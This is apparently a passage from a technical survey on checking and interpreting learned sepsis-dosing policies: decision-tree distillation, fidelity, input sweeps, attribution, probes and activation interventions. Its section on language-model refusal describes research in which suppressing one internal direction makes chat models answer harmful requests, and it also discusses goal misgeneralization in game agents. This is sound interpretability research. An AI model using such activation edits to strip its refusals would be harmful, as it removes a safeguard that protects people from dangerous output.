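Many of the recommendations made sense to the clinicians. Doctors most often chose vasopressors, with or without fluids, in 10 of the 19 regions, while the learned policies did so in seven or eight. The chart's row for region 2 shows how the choice of reward changes the treatment. Blood pressure in this region was slightly low, but lactate and urine output were unremarkable. Two versions of the policy recommended no treatment, while the version rewarded for blood pressure recommended vasopressors, as doctors did.

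The policy's recommendations in regions 6 and 7 looked more doubtful. Patients in region 6 had already received a lot of fluid and vasopressor and needed extra oxygen, so doctors may have held back fluid for fear that it would enter the lungs. Patients in region 7 had already received high doses of vasopressor. The policy tended to recommend both treatments in both regions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the policy was more likely than clinicians to recommend further treatment after heavy earlier dosing, and that similar cases needed a closer look. The policy's variables included past doses, so missing dose information is unlikely to explain the difference. The records alone cannot show whether the doctors were too cautious or the policy was too aggressive.

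The patients in regions 17 and 18 had the most severe low blood pressure, along with high lactate. Doctors were divided about how to treat them, and two versions of the policy recommended doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients were likely to do badly whatever the treatment, so the algorithm found little benefit in treating them. Confounding could also explain the recommendation, because doing nothing would look better than it is if doctors gave drugs mainly to the sickest patients in these regions. In either case, a hospital should not adopt this advice just because the policy has a good average score, and clinicians can easily find the advice because there are only 19 rows to read.

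Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, found a related fault in a sepsis model by altering patients' measurements. As lactate rose, the model lowered the vasopressor dose, contrary to treatment guidelines. They warn that a policy can learn this kind of pattern by copying clinicians who withdraw treatment from dying patients, and that neither imitation error nor fitted Q-evaluation can detect it.

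Zhang's team read the progress notes of 50 patients to find out why doctors had departed from the recommendations. The notes contained general plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated" but no reasons for particular decisions. Reviewers of old records will often have to guess at those reasons.

Clinicians should also see how many patients each recommendation is based on. The inspection focused on regions where at least two treatments had ten or more patients each. With ten patients and a mortality of 30%, the standard error of the mortality estimate is about 14 percentage points, which is larger than most plausible treatment effects.

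Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, call the earlier method a heuristic without theoretical guarantees, although the two papers share an author, Finale Doshi-Velez. Their own algorithm recommends action *a* in state *s* only if

n(s, a) ≥ N and Q(s, a) ≥ V(s)

where n is the number of times doctors took the action there, N is a minimum that the team sets, and Q and V are the estimated values of the action and of current practice. Everywhere else the algorithm defers to the clinician. Sharma and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse than current practice the result can be, and the limit depends on N instead of the number of states and actions. The proof covers bad luck in small samples. It does not cover mottled skin, because it assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant.

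### Following simulated patients

A chart of regions shows what the policy recommends but not what its model predicts will happen next. That prediction can be absurd even when the recommendation looks reasonable.

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and used it to simulate patients. Each simulation starts from a real patient's state. The policy picks a dose, the model draws the next state from its learned probabilities, and the process repeats until the simulated patient survives or dies, or 20 steps have passed. Clinical reviewers then compare the simulated courses with the real patient's record, including the doctors' notes.

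Nobody can read thousands of courses this way, so the team searched where flaws seemed most likely. They looked for states in which the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors gave, and for patients who did far better in the simulation than in reality. They examined one patient from each search.

The first was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors usually gave patients in her state no vasopressor and 30 mL of fluid over four hours, enough to keep the drip open. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor dose of 0.13 µg per kg per minute. Her scans had already shown signs of fluid in the lungs, and her doctors later gave her drugs to remove fluid. In most of the simulated courses, she left intensive care while still on a vasopressor.

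The policy preferred this dose because all six patients who had received it in this state survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92%) who received the usual treatment. At a 92% survival rate, a group of six would all survive about 60% of the time, so the data give almost no reason to prefer the aggressive dose. The AI Clinician's rule against rare treatments allowed the dose because it required only five prior uses. With the method of Sharma and colleagues, a minimum of 50 would have left the decision to the doctor.

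The other patient had advanced lung cancer and pneumonia, and died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. In all five simulations, he was alive 90 days later, in two of them after a stay of just four hours, although changing his fluids and vasopressors could not have removed the tumour.

Two cases do not prove that a model is wrong in general, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore checked each suspicion against the full data:

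- **Rare doses.** In the 100 states where doctors chose the policy's preferred treatment least often, it had an average of 6.4 observations, compared with 154.5 for the most common treatment. The usual practice was to give no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87. The 100 states made up 26% of the training data.
- **Leaving on vasopressors.** Among recorded patients who left and survived, 4.9% were on a vasopressor in their last step. In the simulations, 52.8% were. The records store the highest dose in each four-hour step, so a patient who stopped the drug early in the last step still appears to leave on it.
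- **Leaving too early.** The original team cut records off after 20 steps and attached each patient's eventual survival or death to the last one, as if the stay had ended there. The model does not keep track of time, so it spreads these artificial endings over earlier steps.

Reading two patients' notes revealed three faults in the model as a whole. But the method cannot show how common bad recommendations are, because it deliberately selects suspicious cases. It also needs a model that predicts patients' responses, and many reinforcement learning methods do not build one.

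### Records that carry the estimate

A small number of records can also distort the evaluation of a policy. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, measure how much the estimated value changes when they leave out a single recorded step:

influence of step j = |V without j − V| / |V|

Here V is the estimate from all the data. A doctor reviews every step with an influence above 5%. If the doctor considers these steps typical, the team can be more confident in the estimate. Otherwise, the team can remove or correct the doubtful steps, restrict the estimate to patients those steps do not affect, or declare it unreliable.

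The team tried this on 346 intensive care stays with low blood pressure, using fitted Q-evaluation. Six of the 6,863 steps exceeded the threshold. One of them, with an influence of 29%, contained a sudden drop in blood pressure that nobody had treated. The patient was alert, urine output was normal, and the readings before and after were stable. An intensive care doctor judged the drop to be a measurement error or a harmless dip. When the team replaced the low reading with the last normal one, 80 mmHg, the step lost its influence.

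In another flagged step, a patient deteriorated sharply but received fluids only in the following step. The doctor attributed this to a wrong time stamp. Moving two fluid treatments one step earlier removed the influence here too. A reviewer might find this kind of timing error by comparing twenty patients' original records, but the influence score directly identified a case that affected the result.

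The method can reject some estimates without a doctor's opinion. If an influential step leads to a state where no similar patient received the recommended treatment, the estimate depends on evidence missing from the records. In a chemotherapy simulation, the method found such a dead end in a dataset whose estimate was wrong by 38%.

Finding no influential records is much weaker evidence. Confounding can spread over thousands of records, none of which matters much alone. If two records contain the same error, the search can miss both, because removing one leaves the other in place. The flagged records also depend on the evaluation method, so a team that switches from fitted Q-evaluation to importance sampling has to repeat the search. A doctor may judge a record more harshly after learning that it counts against the policy, so the team should withhold that information until the doctor has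 judged the record.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

If the policy is a neural network, a team can train a simpler model to imitate it, a process called *distillation*. The simpler model is often a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions (is mean arterial pressure below 60?) that ends in an action. The questions and end points are called nodes, and the end points are also called leaves.

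*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that much later work builds on. VIPER records what the network does in each state and trains a decision tree on these examples. It then lets the tree act, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, adds these to the examples and trains a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

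Not all examples count equally. VIPER draws each state with a probability proportional to

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

the difference between the value of following the network and the value of the worst possible action. If the best choice for one patient is worth 44 and the worst 10, the weight is 34. For a stable patient with values of 90 and 88, it is 2. The tree thus learns most carefully where the network's estimates put the most at stake. If the network wrongly estimates that leaving low blood pressure untreated does little harm, though, the weight is small and the tree can be careless in exactly that situation.

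On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that played perfectly, while an earlier method without these weights needed 7,967 nodes. A 31-node tree was enough for a simplified version of the game, and it could be checked by a verification program to see whether it would ever lose. The program found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in that situation. Bastani and colleagues added a question at the top of the tree to handle this case, and the program then proved that the tree never loses.

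A similar proof for sepsis would require an accurate model of how patients respond. But a rule like scenario A (blood pressure below 55, almost no treatment) concerns only the current state and dose, so a program can check every leaf of a tree to see whether it could leave a patient with a pressure of 54 untreated.

Hospitals cannot use VIPER in full, because that would mean letting a half-trained tree treat patients to see which states it reaches. They can instead copy the network's choices in recorded states. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 simplified policies for games and simulated robots in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They found that plain copying worked less well than methods that also learn from the states the copy reaches.

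The other difficulty is that a tree can be too large to read. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot kept 96% of the network's reward but had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) limited the size of its trees to 1,024, and for the same kind of robot the average reward fell from 8,898 to 5,023. On easier tasks the loss was small, and one tree for landing a spacecraft scored higher than its network.

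A decision tree distilled from a policy can still be too large for most people to read. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), the trees contain between about 1,800 and 4,200 questions, which suits a verification program but not a clinician. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can trace a single decision through a deep VIPER tree but cannot work out its decisions by themselves, and proposes tree programs that people can edit. Kohler and colleagues make a similar distinction between following one decision and reading a whole policy. A doctor at the bedside needs to follow one decision, while someone who validates the policy before release needs to read all of it.

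### When 98% fidelity is too low

*Fidelity* is the share of cases in which the simplified model picks the same action as the policy it explains. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) used a decision tree with 100 leaves to approximate a neural network that reconfigures a power grid, with a fidelity of 78.3%. A larger model is not always more faithful. A collection of 100 larger trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, reached a fidelity of only 63.3%.

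Even a fidelity of 98% leaves about 19,700 disagreements between the tree and the policy over the 984,269 decision points in the AI Clinician safety study. Festor and colleagues report that the retrained policy made 18,929 unsafe recommendations. A tree that showed a safe dose in each of those cases and matched the policy everywhere else would have a fidelity of 98.1%. A clinician who read the whole tree would wrongly conclude that the policy never breaks a rule.

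A tree can fail on a rarer hazard and still have an even higher overall fidelity. The last column below gives the overall fidelity of a tree that is wrong at every decision point in one scenario and right at all others.

| Scenario | Decision points | Overall fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| A: very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 97.0% |
| B: high blood pressure | 118,869 | 87.9% |
| C: low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | 661 | 99.9% |
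| D: fluid overload without low blood pressure | 9,409 | 99.0% |

The remedy is to measure fidelity within each scenario. Suppose the policy leaves low blood pressure untreated at 12,000 of the decision points in scenario A, the tree recommends treatment at all of them, and the two agree everywhere else. Overall fidelity is 98.8%, but fidelity within the scenario is 59%. The most useful figure is the share of the policy's unsafe recommendations that the tree reproduces, which is zero here. These measurements don't require new patients or a doctor's time, because a computer can run both models on every recorded state.

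Small trees are especially likely to miss rare hazards. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, a study of heart failure trials, simplified its predictions into trees with at most eight leaves and required each leaf to hold at least 5% of patients, which is a sensible way to avoid unstable rules. In the sepsis data, the same minimum would require 49,213 decision points per leaf, so scenarios A, C and D could never have a leaf of their own.

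High fidelity does not guarantee good results either. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one simple policy differs from the best policy in a single state but earns nothing, while another differs almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward. With 300 steps, the first has a fidelity of 99.7% and the second 0.3%. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports milder cases from real tests, including a copy that matched its original in 82.9% of cases but played the game Ms. Pac-Man badly, and a tree with a fidelity of 54.7% that outperformed its original in another game.

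Researchers who simplify policies have rarely checked the actions that matter most for safety. *Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA*, a driving-simulator study, notes that earlier work typically examined general behaviour rather than whether a simplified policy still brakes when it should.

### Making the policy itself readable

The tree's fidelity to the network matters only while the network selects treatments and the tree is used to explain it. If the hospital uses the tree itself, reviewers can read the exact policy that will run. The tree then needs its own evaluation, because the network's estimated value does not apply to it. The team might reasonably question whether it still needs the network. *SPOT* (2025) accordingly recommends optimising a small tree directly for reward, without a network to copy.

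Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, go further and start from the doctors' behaviour. They train a decision tree to predict what doctors do. The tree sorts patients into groups that received similar treatment, and the policy recommends the most common treatment in each group. A looser version allows the three most common treatments, in proportion to how often doctors chose them. The team tested both versions on 11,482 patients with sepsis, using the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations and its scale from −100 to +100.

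| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common treatments | 75.1 | 629 |
| Four reinforcement learning policies | 67.3 to 89.3 | 1.7 to 19.3 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

A policy that picked doses at random received the highest score, based on the equivalent of fewer than two patients' data. The scores of the reinforcement learning policies are only slightly more trustworthy. The readable policies are supported by far more evidence, but their advantage over doctors is small, and for the most common treatment it falls within the variation between repeated splits of the data. The advantage was clearer in rheumatoid arthritis, which the team also studied.

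Matsson and colleagues argue that a policy nobody can evaluate has little practical value, and that an opaque one can hide errors from experts who would recognise them. The usual objection is that simplification discards useful detail, and the running robot that lost 44% of its reward supports it. Matsson and colleagues also concede that small trees may sometimes fit the data poorly. Kohler and colleagues found that simpler policies do not necessarily perform worse, but that no single type of policy is best for every task.

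A team can measure how much the lost detail mattered in a simulator, but usually not with hospital records, because an effective sample size of 1.7 is too small to tell useful detail from noise. Simplifying may also lose little in sepsis, where information about doses barely improved the predictions that Park and colleagues tested. Matsson's trees predicted what doctors do almost as well as a neural network for sepsis, and better than one for rheumatoid arthritis. The readable version is therefore the better default for a dosing policy learned from records. The case for a network is stronger in something like insulin dosing, where a team can use a realistic simulator to test whether it helps.

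A policy based on common practice cannot recommend a better treatment that few doctors use, and it can make a common mistake universal. Doctors left very low blood pressure almost untreated in 54% of cases. If the tree put patients with very low blood pressure in one group and no treatment was the most common choice there, the policy would leave all of them untreated.

The repair Bastani and colleagues made to their Pong tree would also work here. A clinician can add a question at the top of the sepsis tree that sends any patient with a pressure below 55 to a separate branch, which always leads to treatment or a call to a doctor. The rest of the tree stays the same, and the new branch does not depend on how many such patients the records contain.

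## Testing whether a learned constraint works as described

If a hospital keeps a neural network instead of replacing it with a decision tree, clinicians usually get a description of what the network does, such as "the policy does not recommend norepinephrine when mean arterial pressure is above 95". The description may come from a distilled tree, a learned cost function or someone who read a few hundred recommendations. It can fit nearly all of the network's recommendations and still be wrong about the reason for them. The policy will then break the constraint when the stated reason and the real one lead to different recommendations for a patient.

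Reviewers can check such a description in four ways. They can change an input and see how the dose responds, calculate how much each input contributed to the dose, look for the constraint in the network's internal activity, or change that activity and see whether the dose changes too. Each method goes deeper into the network than the one before and can support a stronger claim about the mechanism. But changing an input, the simplest test, catches some faults that the next two can miss.

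### Blood pressure or urine output

Suppose a policy recommends norepinephrine at 0.135 µg per kg per minute whenever a patient passes less than 50 mL of urine an hour, and no norepinephrine otherwise. It makes no use of blood pressure. The team does not know this and sees only the recommendations at 10,000 recorded decision points:

| | Urine below 50 mL an hour | Urine 50 mL an hour or more | Drug withheld |
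|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure above 95 | 60 | 1,940 | 97% |
| Pressure 95 or lower | 5,000 | 3,000 | 37.5% |

Kidneys need blood pressure to produce urine, so in these records patients with high pressure usually pass plenty of it. The policy withholds norepinephrine at 97% of the decision points with high pressure. The 60 exceptions, where it wrongly recommends the drug, come from patients on dialysis, who pass almost no urine whatever their pressure. A reviewer could easily dismiss these exceptions as noise, but the policy would also wrongly withhold norepinephrine from a patient whose pressure has dropped to 54 while a diuretic keeps the urine flowing.

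### Changing one input

In an input sweep, a reviewer takes one patient's record, changes a single measurement in steps across the threshold and notes the recommended dose at each step. For example, the reviewer raises a dialysis patient's recorded pressure from 70 to 120 in steps of 5. The policy recommends 0.135 at all eleven values, so the description is wrong. In a second sweep, the reviewer keeps the pressure at 100 and raises the urine output from 0 to 100 mL an hour. The recommendation stops at 50 mL an hour.

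A sweep should cross the threshold and start from several different patients, including unusual ones. If the reviewer starts with someone who passes 80 mL an hour and tests only pressures above 95, the policy withholds the drug every time and appears to respect the constraint. The fault shows up only when the sweep continues down to 50 and the policy still withholds the drug.

Changing one number can also create a record that no patient could have. Mean pressure is roughly the diastolic pressure plus a third of the gap between diastolic and systolic, so a reading of 80 over 50 gives a mean of 60. If the reviewer raises the mean to 100 and leaves the systolic pressure at 80, the mean exceeds the systolic pressure, which is the maximum. The network has never processed such a record, so its answer means little. The reviewer has to change all three pressures together but leave urine output unchanged,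 because it is only correlated with pressure and changing it too would hide the fault.

Sweeps also work on learned cost functions. Patient records often cannot show whether doctors avoid a high vasopressor dose or only a sudden jump to it. A reviewer can find out which of the two a trained network penalises by keeping the current dose high and varying the previous one. The sweep does not settle whether that is the right thing to penalise, which is a medical question.

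### Moving the coin

A well-known example of a policy that learned the wrong cue comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level, has to avoid enemies and pits, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so heading for the coin and heading right earned the same reward. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

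An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, compared agents with a baseline of this kind on 50,000 test levels. The standard agent collected the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than the baseline, and even that small lead may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent trained with an alternative method collected the coin 71.7% of the time, 16.2 points above the baseline, so the baseline collected it about 55% of the time. The 97% in the urine example needs the same comparison, because a policy that ignores pressure can also produce it.

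More varied training largely solved the problem in the game. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it then handled coins placed anywhere in the level. Hospitals cannot vary their patients this way, but they can check whether the training data include enough people on dialysis.

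It is hard to guess in advance which cue a policy will learn. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also used mazes but found that shape tended to matter more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach one object, or two different objects in succession, and tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, since a single score per object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

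Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not include. So if a team discovers the fault with urine output and retrains the policy with a penalty for giving the drug at high pressure, it should repeat the urine sweep as well as the pressure sweep, because the retrained policy may respond to both urine output and pressure.

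### Dividing the credit among inputs

A sweep tests one hypothesis at a time, so a team with 44 variables may prefer to start with an attribution method, which estimates how much each input contributed to a particular output.

Saliency methods commonly measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. For a patient who passes 80 mL of urine an hour, a slight change in any measurement leaves the recommended dose at zero, so saliency for the dose would be zero for every input. A real network calculates smoother scores before it picks a dose, and saliency for those scores would be nonzero. But it would still describe only the effect of small changes to this patient's measurements, while the constraint concerns what happens on the other side of a threshold.

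SHAP, a popular method for clinical data, adds the inputs one by one in every possible order and averages how much each addition changes the prediction. The result depends on how the method fills in the inputs it has not yet added. It can draw them from patients who resemble this one on the inputs already added, or from all patients regardless. Take a patient with a pressure of 100 and a urine output of 80, and for simplicity count only whether each value is above its threshold:

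| Inputs added so far | Drug withheld, rest filled in from similar patients | Drug withheld, rest filled in from all patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| Pressure | 97% | 49.4% |
| Urine output | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| **Credit to pressure** | **23.8 points** | **0 points** |
| **Credit to urine output** | **26.8 points** | **50.6 points** |

In the middle column, pressure raises the figure by 47.6 points if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, for an average of 23.8. Pressure therefore gets almost half the credit even though the policy doesn't use it. The right-hand column gives the correct answer for this policy, but filling in values from all patients can produce combinations that no real patient has. An attribution report is therefore hard to interpret unless it states which version the team used.

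Researchers have used attribution longest in video games, where saliency maps highlight the parts of the screen that affect an agent's choice. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus et al., 2018) reported that such maps helped non-experts reason about agents. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined the conclusions that researchers were drawing from the maps. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers, but only three of those claims came with more direct experimental evidence.

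Atrey and colleagues then tested three plausible explanations by changing the games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the map highlighted the area around a tunnel through the brick wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when the team shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not move with the tunnel as it should have if that explanation were right.

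The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The team froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. The agent did worse to varying degrees, but the maps stayed nearly the same, and changes in saliency were only weakly correlated with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The agent depended on the score display in some way, but nobody could have predicted from the maps which changes would do the most harm. The third explanation was that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies, because these seemed to be highlighted more. The team found no substantial relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency, so observers had probably imagined the pattern.

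Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by experiment. If attribution ranks blood pressure first, the hypothesis is that changing blood pressure will change the dose, and a sweep over blood pressure values can test this in minutes.

Attribution can explain individual errors well. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues applied it to a CoinRun agent whose estimate of its chance of success suddenly jumped from 95% to 98%. They traced the jump to a yellow-brown shape in the background that the network had mistaken for a coin. The attributions also showed that coins contributed to the estimate on ordinary levels. But the same model ran past the coin when other researchers moved it.

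The estimated chance of success is also a different output from the action. Many agents have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how well things are going. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images with and without a visible coin and found no significant difference. The estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level. When the team made that wall permeable, the actor kept going right and passed through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Even someone who understood the critic perfectly would have predicted the actor's behavior incorrectly. If a sepsis policy is trained with an actor and a critic, reviewers need attributions for the recommended dose, because attributions for predicted survival may not explain the dose.

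### Reading the network's internal activity

A neural network computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, between its input and output. A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to predict some property from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property.

In the urine example, a probe for "pressure above 95" would probably work very well on the early layers because pressure is one of the inputs. A report that the network "represents high blood pressure" would then be true but would not be evidence that the policy obeys the constraint. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for a simple model to extract.

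Probes are more informative when they test for something that is not obvious from the input. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game, so it was unclear whether it planned ahead. The team trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones trained on the raw board, which suggests that they were not just computing the moves from the board position.

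Internal activations can also help reviewers tell whether a policy has the wrong goal or the wrong information. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot show what an agent's goal is, because an agent that is wrong about its surroundings may fail to reach a goal it is pursuing. The researchers decoded a language model's internal map of a grid and compared the model's moves with both that map and the actual grid. A hospital could use a similar approach when a policy recommends norepinephrine for a patient whose blood pressure is 100. If a probe decodes a pressure of 75 from the activations, the software may have replaced a missing measurement with an average, and retraining the policy would not fix that.

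These methods may not carry over easily to hospital data. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations of how networks work internally come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a paper on robots, cautions that a policy's activations may not divide into clean concepts. A sepsis policy may not represent high blood pressure separately, but only a mixture of blood pressure, lactate and urine output that roughly means "stable".

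### Changing the internal activity

To test whether a policy uses the information that a probe detects, researchers change the activations without changing the input. In the urine example, they could take a dialysis patient with a pressure of 70 and shift the activations to those typical of a pressure of 100. If the recommendation stays at 0.135, pressure does not control it. If shifting the activations for urine output stops the recommendation, urine output is the real cause.

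This test can also give a false confirmation, because pressure and urine output usually rise together and a probe trained on ordinary records may pick up some of both. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction then changes the representation of urine output too. When the policy stops recommending the drug, the experiment appears to confirm that it responds to pressure, although it may be responding to urine output. Atrey and colleagues call a change that alters more than intended a "fat-hand" intervention. A team can reduce the risk by training the probe on patients with similar urine output but different pressures.

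Bush and colleagues tested their probes this way in Sokoban levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally took the short one. They altered the activations to represent the long route and counted how often the agent then took it. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random directions of similar size.

| Layer altered | Longer walk: trained probe | Longer walk: random | Longer push: trained probe | Longer push: random |
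|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the agent uses the decoded plans. The comparison with random directions is necessary because some of them also changed the agent's route. Their success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so a single random direction would have been a poor control. The 200 levels of each type were rotated and mirrored versions of 25 designs, so the effective sample for each type is somewhat smaller than 200.

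Changing an agent's internal representations can even create a constraint. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), researchers gave every position in one room a representation opposite to that of the agent's goal. The agent then found routes to the goal that avoided the room. The paper calls these experiments preliminary.

### Refusal in language models

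Researchers have also studied a learned constraint in much larger networks, chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. This constraint is spread over billions of numbers rather than written as a rule. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues reported that, in each chat model they examined, one direction in the internal activity largely controlled refusal. The models answered harmful requests they normally refused when the researchers suppressed this direction, and refused harmless ones when they strengthened it.

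Later studies showed that this explanation was incomplete. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, identified several directions that affect refusal independently, and whole regions of directions that control it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that a model's activity can mark a request as harmless even while the model refuses it. Similarly, one part of a dosing policy's network could register high pressure while another withholds the drug, and either part could fail.

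Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond a model's abilities. Each category had its own direction, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect: the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The refusals differed mainly in style. When the team suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time in several categories unrelated to safety. Someone who had only strengthened the directions and counted refusals could have missed this and concluded that all 11 were the same mechanism.

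*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (November 2026) reported evidence that one model has two separate refusal circuits, one of which also affects how the model words its refusals. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that one reasoning model's refusals depend on both its written reasoning and its internal activity.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides the closest parallel to the urine example. It tests whether refusal depends on a model's broad representation of right and wrong. In the language model OLMo-3, a probe could read moral content from the activations with 100% accuracy at every stage of training examined, but refusal depended little on that content and mostly on a narrower signal of harm. Someone who had seen only the probe's results might have concluded that the model refuses on moral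 grounds.

The main experiment covered one model and 42 matched pairs of requests, and the other models behaved differently. Refusal responded to broader moral content in Llama, while the result for Qwen was unclear. In GPT-OSS, refusal responded to harm, but the model's written reasoning could change the decision in either direction. Reblitz-Richardson's comparison suggests that test results for one network do not automatically apply to another, even if both refuse similar requests. A hospital should therefore repeat the tests if its supplier replaces the network behind a dosing policy.

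### Other routes to a violation

Hilton and colleagues had a similar difficulty with CoinRun years earlier. They identified a feature that detected buzzsaws, one of the game's obstacles, and edited the network to remove its effect. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed, which showed that the network used the feature. But when the team made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the unedited agent lost 32.2% of levels to them. The edit had therefore caused only about 40% as many buzzsaw failures as making the buzzsaws invisible. Further editing could not raise that figure much above half without damaging other abilities, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

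Extra ways of detecting a hazard are welcome, but a policy may also have extra routes to a forbidden dose that the same experiments can miss. A successful intervention supports a claim about one mechanism in the patients that the team tested, which is not enough to establish that "the policy never recommends norepinephrine above a pressure of 95" for every possible patient.

Suppose retraining has given the network a mechanism that subtracts 4 points from the score for norepinephrine when pressure is above 95. The policy recommends the drug if the total score is above zero. In 500 test patients with high pressure, the other inputs never add more than 3 points, so the policy never recommends it. When the team disables the mechanism, the policy starts recommending the drug, which confirms that the mechanism works. Then a patient arrives with a pressure of 110, a very high lactate and failing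 kidneys. The mechanism still subtracts 4 points, as the team described, but the other inputs add 5, so the total is 1 and the policy recommends norepinephrine.

More test patients would help, but only up to a point. If a team finds no violations among 500 randomly chosen cases, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (the upper 95% limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases, a standard approximation). The safety study of the retrained AI Clinician contained 118,869 decision points with a pressure above 95, and 0.6% of those is about 710. A team also cannot test every combination of values. With 44 variables and only three values for each, a computer that tested a million patients a second would need about 31 million years.

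A search program can look for violations more efficiently by starting from real patients and changing their measurements in whatever direction moves the policy's recommendation closer to the forbidden dose. If it finds a realistic patient for whom the policy breaks the rule, the description is wrong, but a violation may still exist even if the search finds none. Verification programs can sometimes prove that a small network obeys a rule for every input in a range, as they can for a decision tree, but the proof becomes much harder as networks grow.

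If the pressure reading is correct, an action filter blocks the drug however the policy reached its recommendation, but the tests are still worth doing. In the urine example, they would show the hospital that the filter will have to block the drug for almost every dialysis patient with high pressure. They would also show that the patient on a diuretic whose pressure is 54 is not getting the drug, which this filter cannot fix.

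## Designing the override

The patient on a diuretic needs norepinephrine but is not getting it, and a person has to order it. The system's designers largely determine whether anyone does so in time, because they choose who acts by default, how long that person has to act, what happens after a rejection and who can change the limits.

### Advice, approval or automatic action

| Design | What the clinician does | If nobody responds |
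|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Reads the suggestion and writes any new order | The existing prescription continues |
| Approval before action | Accepts or rejects an order that the system has prepared | The existing prescription continues |
| Automatic action with a stop | Watches, and interrupts if necessary | The patient gets the new dose |

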